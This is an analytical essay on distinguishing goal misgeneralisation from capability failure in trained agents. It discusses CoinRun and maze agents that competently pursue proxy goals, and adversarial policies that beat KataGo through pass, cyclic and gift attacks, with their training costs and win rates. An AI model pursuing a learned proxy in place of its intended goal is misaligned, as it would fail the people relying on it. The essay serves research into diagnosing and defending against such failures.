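Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the competent kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, as they call it, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective from the one it trained on. Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall.

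The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles on the way, so it could still play. It acted as if its goal were to move right, which had led to the coin in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues call it a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In their slides, they illustrate this with a change in the picture's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees.

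The agent paid some attention to the coin, since it missed it less often than an agent that cannot see the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level.

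These repairs show that the training method could produce an agent that pursues the coin. A defender of the ability account could still say that the original agent could not recognise a coin away from the wall, a possibility Langosco and colleagues mention. But this would explain only why the agent fails to stop for the coin, not why it reaches the right-hand end so skilfully.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. It compares the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule from observations to moves. If the agent earns little of the intended reward, but its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

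They tried the test on paths they had generated in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths leading directly to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The test worked because the researchers had supplied a short list of possible goals, almost all of the form "reach this square". They concede that a useful list is hard to write for most environments and that the calculation soon becomes too large.

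### Rare training cases and scattered errors

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. They consider a proxy goal, such as going to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is. In most training levels, the best way to reach the corner is also the best way to reach the cheese. Suppose this is false in 1 per cent of levels, and that the reward in each level is between 0 and 1. The average reward of an agent that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this agent. They proved only that this can happen, and in CoinRun a small share of unusual levels was enough to help agents a great deal in learning the right goal.

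As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between what it earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that ignores the cheese will soon face levels with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that if the agent's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, its average earnings on any mix of levels are within ε of the best possible. In their experiments with small grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

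An exploiter does something similar in a zero-sum game by steering play towards positions where the program loses. But the theorem guarantees only the agent's payoff, not its goal. An agent could meet that guarantee and keep an extra goal that doesn't lower its payoff, like the player fined for bluffing in Kuhn poker. The method also needs training levels that distinguish the two goals, with a correct reward in those levels.

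Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question about language models, which is whether their errors are systematic or incoherent. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is the scatter around that answer. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and 1 for one that is right on average but scatters its answers.

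Models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, made more incoherent errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The tests covered science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias.

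Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Inconsistent failures are some evidence against a stable goal, since an agent pursuing one should usually reach similar outcomes. But consistent errors are weak evidence for a wrong goal. A poker program that rounds a bet of 150 chips down to 100 makes the same mistake every time because it lacks that bet size. Random moves are not always errors either. Agent A randomizes its moves because its copy would exploit a predictable player. Since A and B choose each move with the same probability, no measure based only on their moves can distinguish them.

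### Many goals for one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that measuring behaviour better would not be enough to tell a wrong goal from a limited ability. Even if an observer knows an agent's policy π completely, any reward function is compatible with it, because the agent's planner could ignore the reward and always return π.

To show that simplicity does not help either, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then give three silly explanations that fit any policy:

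- the planner always returns π, and the reward is always 0;
- the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Each of the three explanations is almost as short as the shortest possible one. Applying the planner in the shortest explanation to its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. A preference for short explanations therefore cannot rule them out.

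This argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the silly ones. They support this only informally, by noting that human biases are complicated, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating biases from preferences. These points do not quite establish the claim, because a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce behaviour that is just as complicated. Even if the claim is false, we still cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, for the reason given earlier.

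Watching the agent in more situations is not enough, because a silly planner can fit the agent's behavior in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions when they judge each other's motives. To tell A from B, it is enough to assume that each agent does something sensible toward its goal with the moves it has, and that lifting a limit or charging a fee does not change that goal.

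### What else there is to go on

In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked how two scores could be useful if nobody could divide a policy into a planner and a reward. Another replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown the division to be impossible only without additional assumptions, and that "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell whether someone else failed through incompetence. Researchers can also experiment on a trained program by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or changing its instructions.

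The same commenter gave the example of robots that plan their movements by searching for a high reward. The designers wrote the reward by hand, so they know the robot's goal, much as someone can read the payoff in Libratus's code. If the robot does badly in a new setting because the search cannot find a good plan, the natural diagnosis is a limited ability. The commenter also predicted that capability failures would disappear as models grow, while alignment failures would get worse. But a larger model with B's restriction on scissors would still have B's weakness.

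The table shows what would happen to A and B in several experiments, assuming both agents can adjust after each change. Probabilities and values are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Experiment | A, which values rock | B, which has limited scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the same training | No change | No change |
| Let both play scissors freely | No change | Plays the even mix |
| Fix an opponent that plays the even mix | Always plays rock | Has no preference |
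| Charge a fee for rock against that opponent | Plays rock unless the fee exceeds 0.6 | Avoids rock at any fee |
| Double the stakes | Plays 10/30, 13/30, 7/30 | Plays 10/30, 16/30, 4/30 |
| Read value estimates against the even mix | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

### More search or training, and fewer limits

An obvious test is to give the agent more search or training, which researchers have also tried with the Go program KataGo. If a weakness disappears, a lack of computation seems to have caused it. But more training of the same kind changes neither A nor B. B already has the best strategy its limit allows, so someone who attributed every lasting weakness to a wrong goal would misdiagnose B.

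The test can also give the wrong result when the weakness disappears. If A used extra search to prepare for every possible opponent, and not only for its copy, it would switch to the even mix, as in the earlier example. Nobody could exploit A any longer, but it would still value rock.

Training can also change the agent's goal. The CoinRun agents trained with randomly placed coins learned to pursue the coin, but this does not show that the original agent was trying to reach it. Extra search avoids this problem because it leaves the trained network unchanged. However, if the search relies on the network's own estimates of which positions are good, it may only help the agent pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

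Removing a suspected limit is a better way to tell A and B apart. Once B can play scissors freely, it moves to the even mix, and its exploitability falls from 0.2 to 0. A could already play scissors freely, so nothing changes for A. In CoinRun, restoring the picture's normal contrast would be a similar test.

This only works if the investigator suspects the right limit. Lifting a restriction on playing paper would not help B and might make its weakness look like a preference. B must also be able to change its strategy once the limit is lifted. If it learned its strategy during training and no longer learns, it may keep playing scissors 2/15 of the time.

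### Choices that cost nothing, and choices with a price

Against a fixed opponent that plays the even mix, all three gestures earn the same, apart from A's bonus. If A can adapt, it will play rock every time and collect 0.6 a round. B can use any mix within its limit.

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was worthwhile. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The surplus keys earned nothing, and collecting them slightly delayed the reward. The agent seems to have learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

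In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line lay in its way. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's choice shows that it had learned to follow colour.

However, a consistent choice between equal options does not always show a preference. B might play rock every time because rock comes first in its list of moves and its program takes the first of several equal options. In Kuhn poker, two learning methods with the same payoffs produced different rates of bluffing, so even a stable habit may come from the learning method. The test also misses some goals, such as losing.

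A small penalty for choosing rock breaks the tie. If B chose rock only because it was first in the list, it will now stop. A will keep choosing rock at any penalty below 0.6, so raising the penalty until A switches also measures how strong its preference is.

Changing the stakes separates the agents without a special opponent. If a win pays 2 and a loss −2 while A's bonus stays at 0.6, then in self-play

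- rock earns 2(s − p) + 0.6,
- paper earns 2(r − s),
- scissors earns 2(p − r).

All three must again equal 0.2, so r − s and p − r both fall from 0.2 to 0.1. A therefore plays scissors 7/30 of the time, up from 4/30. Doubling the stakes doesn't change B's best strategy, because B's limit doesn't depend on money.

If an agent cannot notice the new payoffs or adapt to them, it will play as before whatever its goal is. Training software can also cancel the change by rescaling rewards to a standard size, as the software for the CoinRun experiments did. With this rescaling, doubling the rewards for both wins and losses may have no effect on training if there are no other rewards. Retraining an agent under new payoffs may also change its goal.

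### Looking at value estimates

Researchers can sometimes look inside the program. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to improve the actor during training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

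Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end by replacing that wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the critic's estimates were a misleading guide to what the agent would do.

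Whether A's estimates reveal its preference for rock depends on the opponent. Against its own copy, A values all three gestures at 0.2, so the preference doesn't show. Against the even mix, it values rock at 0.6 and the others at 0. Even then, the preference would not show if the estimates covered only wins and losses and not the bonus.

B's limit is easiest to see against an opponent who plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Rock and paper are each worth −1/3 to B, and scissors is worth 2/3, yet B plays scissors only 2/15 of the time. An agent that rarely makes the move it values most may be unable to make it more often, or it may have stopped learning. A would show the same mismatch if it kept its old strategy against this opponent, but it would play scissors every time if it could adapt.

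### A queen that comes out early

A's goal is a number written into the example. In a real program, it may be unclear whether a tendency is a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a designer of chess programs who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no explicit statement about bringing the queen out early, and the tendency came from calculations about other things.

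Suppose the program gives a position more points when its pieces can reach more squares. An active queen can reach many squares, so the program tends to bring it out early. If the program leaves the queen at home after it searches deeper and finds that its opponent can chase the queen, the tendency was a mistake about how to win. The designer's phrase "thinks it should" suits this case because it describes a belief, not a desire. Such a mistaken belief is a lack of knowledge, and therefore a capability failure.

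Now suppose the program brings its queen out even when its own search shows that this will lose. If the usual route is blocked, it finds another, and it will give up a pawn to clear the way. We would then naturally call an active queen one of the program's goals, because this predicts its moves better than a fixed rule about queens would. Langosco and colleagues use much the same standard in their formal test. The CoinRun agent shows some of this flexibility, since it gets past obstacles in levels it has never seen and still ends up on the right.

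The code need not contain an explicit rule about queens in either case. A goal in this sense is a matter of degree, so some programs will fall between the two cases. One might give up a pawn, but not a rook, to make its queen active. An opponent needs to know only that the queen will come out, but a programmer who wants to fix the program also needs to know whether a deeper search would prevent it.

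## The blind spot of KataGo, a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but it loses most of its games against certain opponents that beginners can beat. Some people who have studied these losses think that KataGo misjudges the position, while others have argued that it was playing well by a different standard. Nobody built this weakness in on purpose, as was done with agents A and B, so the evidence has to come from KataGo's games, its search and the inside of its network.

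### Capture, life and the end of the game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone placed on either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if its owner cannot save it. Players usually leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them takes moves and gains nothing.

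A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point surrounded only by their stones. White gets a few extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. For games between programs, researchers often use Tromp-Taylor rules, under which all stones still on the board are counted, so no agreement is needed. A single dead stone left by the opponent can then deny a player all the empty points in a region, because those points no longer border only one colour.

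### What KataGo maximises

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead by repeatedly following a line of play to a new position and evaluating it with the network, and each repetition is called a visit. The search spends most of its visits on moves to which the network gives a high probability or that have turned out well so far. If a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

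KataGo learns by self-play. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highly, and its estimate of who will win towards the actual result of each game.

Winning is not quite the whole objective. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu explains that KataGo also values a larger margin, which makes it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final margin in points, positive for a win, the search maximises the expected value of

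sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/B).

Here sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, B is the width of the board, c is a weight, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. Suppose c is 0.5 and x₀ is 0. On a full-sized board, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01 and a win by 19 points is worth 1.25. The margin term always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so every win is still better than every loss. Both terms change sign from the opponent's side, so for a fixed x₀ the game is still zero-sum.

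### An opponent trained against one target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries (exploiters, in the sense used earlier) against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network then available. They estimate that without search this network plays like a weak professional, and that it becomes superhuman with more than about 128 search visits per move.

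The adversaries could place stones or pass like any other player. During training, they could also run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not see its weights. A program that trains by self-play assumes during search that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search to draw KataGo's moves from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network.

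Each adversary began as a small, randomly initialised network that would have lost every game to the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. In the later stages, they also let KataGo search more and more.

### Winning by a pass

The pass attack gets KataGo to stop playing too soon. The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones through the area KataGo controls. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones keep KataGo's territory from counting, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

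This adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, or 88 per cent if it also simulated KataGo's search. The attack no longer worked at 32 visits.

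In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, although it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version, which confirms that passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses. But the change sometimes forced KataGo to play in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, when it should have passed. In one example, this turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5.

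### The ring

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the altered KataGo, which could no longer lose by passing early. This adversary learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it.

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game, analysed by team member Kellin Pelrine, an expert player. By move 9, KataGo put its chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and a strong human would have agreed that it was ahead. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around that group, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. It didn't play them, and it lost by 83.5 points.

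The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. An earlier version that used only 7.6 per cent already won 94 per cent of its games against the altered KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The finished adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
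| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so nobody could rely on that much search in ordinary play.

If the adversary plays black and white equally often, the value of the game averages 0. A win rate of 97.3 per cent then gives an estimated lower bound on KataGo's exploitability of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. This is close to the saturation described earlier.

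### Beginners, experts and other programs

The adversary is not a strong Go player. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server and ranked at about novice level. In these games it wrongly modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have helped much.

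People can learn the attack, too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo and still modeled its opponent as KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other players used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

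Wu, quoted in Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Poker programs such as Slumbot showed a similar gap. Wu's description does not explain why KataGo has this gap.

### Three defences and a gift

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the cyclic adversary won only about 6 per cent of games against the new network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the sample game they show, the ring was at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

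Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tested two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, which it played in 18 per cent of its training games, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

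They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
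| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But recapturing would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid to prevent endless repetition. The adversary arranges the position so that KataGo's inability to recapture brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo's mistake is odd because its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

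The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and the gift attack also weakened with more search. After each round of the arms race, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. But new attacks kept succeeding, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the program they beat.

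The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. By 2026, a major release of KataGo supported transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. That description is about average strength, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness as the convolutional networks. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it, so it remains open whether the new networks judge rings correctly.

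### Misjudging rings

The simplest explanation of the cyclic attack is a capability failure. KataGo plays to win, but its network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. A convolutional network passes information about a group from each point to its neighbours. Wu suggested that in a ring, this information can travel all the way round without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and overestimate how many the group has.

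KataGo's estimates are consistent with a misjudgment. In most of the games it lost, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game the estimate was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254 and below 1 per cent again at move 266. It changed twice more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. KataGo would not need to be so wrong about who was winning if it were knowingly giving up the game for something else.

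Wang and colleagues also found more direct evidence by constructing pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. In the 26th layer of the network, a few channels (sets of values that cover the whole board) responded strongly to whether the ring was complete. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Wang and colleagues caution that the mistake may begin in an earlier layer, but the comparison shows that the network reacts to the ring itself, even when the ring makes no difference to the game.

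The games that the adversary lost are less clear. In all ten that the team examined, KataGo had formed a ring or something very close to one. In four, the adversary could have captured it immediately or a move later but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke out, which might mean it had detected the threat, but the moves it used are also ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead.

### What search can and cannot repair

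More search lowered the adversary's win rate, as one would expect if KataGo lacked computation. But the win rate could also have fallen because KataGo built fewer rings when it searched more. To rule this out, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost and picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but preferred a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

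The adversary that trained against more search set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before it lost the ring in games where it had 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before in games where it had 10 million. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The search corrects the network only when it follows a line far enough for the capture to become obvious. But it selects which lines to follow partly from the network's probabilities and estimates. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may give few visits to the moves that would show it can be captured. A weakness can therefore survive a billion visits, as agent B's survived further training, without this being strong evidence of a wrong goal.

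### Why the mistake is so common

Other Go programs make the same mistake, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). In a forum discussion that year, a commenter reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings in test positions. Those results don't prove that an opponent can force such a position in a game, but humans have done so against several of these programs, winning with the cyclic attack.

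The shared mistake suggests that the cause lies in how researchers build and train such programs rather than in an accident of KataGo's training. It does not by itself settle whether the programs have a false belief or a wrong goal, since similar training could produce the same wrong goal in many programs.

A comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to KataGo's developer, suggests that the blind spot reflects what is worth learning. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and easy for a network to recognise. Large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of normal games. Judging them correctly would presumably require a more complicated method, which would take up capacity that the network could use for more common situations.

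The transformer made the same mistake, so the mistake cannot come only from the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points. Rarity may explain why KataGo first learned a faulty method, but it doesn't explain why KataGo still lost to new ring attacks after the arms race had exposed it to many of them.

During the arms race, KataGo learned about particular kinds of rings without learning a general rule. Forgetting was not the main problem, since KataGo could generally still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds when it used at least 16 visits per move. These results support only half of what one commenter suggested in 2023, which was that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this while learning about another, and so cycle like players of rock-paper-scissors.

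### The dispute over the rules

When Wang and colleagues first published the pass attack in 2022, several Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. Under the rules people use, its opponent's scattered stones would have been dead and KataGo would have won easily. KataGo is mainly for human users, who would be annoyed if it kept playing to capture stones everyone knows are dead. One commenter praised KataGo for doing what people care about instead of what was easy for a computer to score.

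Wang and colleagues reply that they tested KataGo under rules it had trained on. KataGo trained under many rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The version of Tromp-Taylor used in the tests was at least as common in training as any other. This version removes stones inside completely safe territory, but KataGo's territory in the disputed games was not completely safe. The researchers had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass more readily for human opponents. Some critics then withdrew or softened their objections.

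KataGo may still have had little chance to learn about this danger. Wu estimated that only a few per cent of the training games used the same rules as the tests, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent counting close variants. Two strong players in self-play may also rarely reach a position with dead stones scattered everywhere where a pass would lose. The network may therefore have learned to pass in games where passing was safe, and done the same in the tests.

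KataGo's estimate that it would win by about 135 points does not settle the question, because it is wrong under the rules of the test but might be roughly right if a human removed the dead stones. The effect of search is better evidence. When KataGo searches enough to check what happens after two passes, it calculates that it would lose, so it keeps playing. But the search takes the result of a finished game directly from the rules, so this shows the goal of KataGo as a whole, not what its network alone learned to prefer.

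The dispute matters much less for the cyclic attack, because the adversary captures a large group and KataGo would lose under human rules as well.

### Whether KataGo was after something else

A third explanation is that KataGo competently pursues a learned stand-in for winning. In self-play, surrounding a large part of the board usually accompanies winning. A network might come to value surrounding territory for its own sake, as the CoinRun agent seemed to value reaching the right end of the level. This explanation has some appeal because the adversary lets KataGo take much of the board while preparing its trap.

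KataGo's documented preference for a larger margin cannot be the goal it pursued in place of winning. In the sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits, on the *Cyclic attack* page of the project's website, the adversary's winning margins ranged from 89.5 to 167.5 points. A program that sacrificed wins to get a bigger margin would not lose by so much. KataGo also lost both the game and a large number of points to the pass attack.

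To support the claim that KataGo pursues some other stand-in for winning, researchers would need to show that it keeps doing so after recognising that this will lose the game. The existing evidence suggests that it does not. When KataGo searches far enough ahead, it usually chooses a move that saves the ring, and its estimated chance of winning collapses when the capture becomes obvious. KataGo's success against strong opponents is also some evidence against a crude preference for territory, because such a preference would make it lose games in which it had to give up territory to win.

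If KataGo evaluates the game as already won, the gift in the gift attack may look as harmless as any other move, so it would be weak evidence that KataGo prefers an unnecessary move. The evidence would be stronger if KataGo still made the gift after its search had found the consequences.

These arguments are weaker for the network without search. The network chooses moves directly from what it learned, and nobody has shown whether its choices follow its estimate of winning or something that usually accompanies it. KataGo also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, which could help. It uses this prediction to speed up training but not to choose moves.

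Researchers could compare KataGo's ownership prediction with its estimated chance of winning just before it loses a ring. If both outputs imply that the ring is safe, the network is probably wrong about the ring. If the ownership prediction shows that KataGo will lose the ring, but the network still estimates a 99 per cent chance of winning, it is not using relevant information it has. That could still be a failure to combine information, but the goal explanation would have a specific discrepancy to account for. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. In the pass games, they did compare the predicted score with the predicted winner, and both were wrong in the same direction.

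## Where the account stops applying

The ability account suits games like Go, the game in which KataGo's losses occurred. Go has two players with opposite interests, and apart from the dispute over scoring in the pass attack, nobody doubts that the stones on the board decide who wins. The account's premises depend on these conditions. With three or more players, a player may be unable to guarantee their equilibrium payoff. If the players share an interest, two good strategies may work badly together. If the game is part of a larger one, losing it may be a sensible plan.

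### Three players and one coin

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. The payoffs still add up to zero, so only the number of players has changed.

Choosing heads and tails with equal probability is an equilibrium. Consider a player who picks heads while the other two choose at random. A quarter of the time both of them pick heads and nobody pays. A quarter of the time both pick tails and the player loses 2. The rest of the time they differ, and the player receives 1 from the odd one out. The average is

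1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−2) + 1/2 × 1 = 0.

Tails also averages 0, so no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the equilibrium is worth 0 to everyone.

Now suppose the other two secretly toss one coin before each round and both choose their move by how it lands. They always match, and the third player is the odd one out half the time, whatever it does. It loses 1 a round on average, and each of the others gains 1/2. More computation or training would not help, because a fair coin has no pattern to learn.

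In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can secure the value of the game without knowing what the opponent's coin will show. In this game the equilibrium is worth 0, but the third player cannot guarantee that payoff, however skilled it is. It would lose nothing if it could see the coin, so a defender of the account could say that it lacks knowledge. But by that standard, anyone who loses a hand of poker because the opponent's cards were hidden has shown a lack of ability.

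The definition of exploitability also becomes ambiguous, because "the value of the game" can now mean different things. Suppose the other two choose independently, with no shared coin, and the player knows their probabilities of heads, q₁ and q₂. Writing a for 2q₁ − 1 and b for 2q₂ − 1, the better of heads and tails earns

|a + b|/2 − ab,

which is never negative. If a and b have opposite signs, neither term lowers the total. If they have the same sign, their average size is at least as large as their product, because neither is larger than 1. So a player who can reply to the others always averages at least 0.

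A player who must commit to a strategy first can guarantee only −1. Against two opponents who always pick heads, the even mix is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. Any other mix loses more than 1 either to that pair or to a pair who always pick tails. The two quantities that the minimax theorem makes equal for two players are −1 and 0 here, so the even mix has an exploitability of 1 when measured against 0 and of 0 when measured against −1.

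Treating the other two players as a single opponent that randomizes with a shared coin restores the theorem. The game then has two sides and a value of −1, and the even mix is perfect play. But whether the third player has fallen short now depends on a fact about the other two, namely whether they are colluding.

Another option is to ask how much one player could gain by switching strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploiter's gain is the agent's loss, so this is the same question as before. The two questions differ with three players. When everyone uses the even mix in the coin game, nobody gains by switching alone, but two players who switch together can take 1 a round from the third.

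Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used a measure of this kind for Solly, their program for Liar's Poker, in which players make bids about one another's hidden digits. They trained an exploiter to play against two fixed copies of Solly, and it won about 0.25 units a round, compared with the 2 units a player would earn by winning every round with a successful bid. The figure is only a lower bound, and it doesn't cover two opponents who work together against one copy of Solly.

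### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm faced the same problem when they moved from Libratus to Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Finding an equilibrium is much harder with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write that even if someone could find one efficiently, it is "not clear that playing such an equilibrium strategy would be wise".

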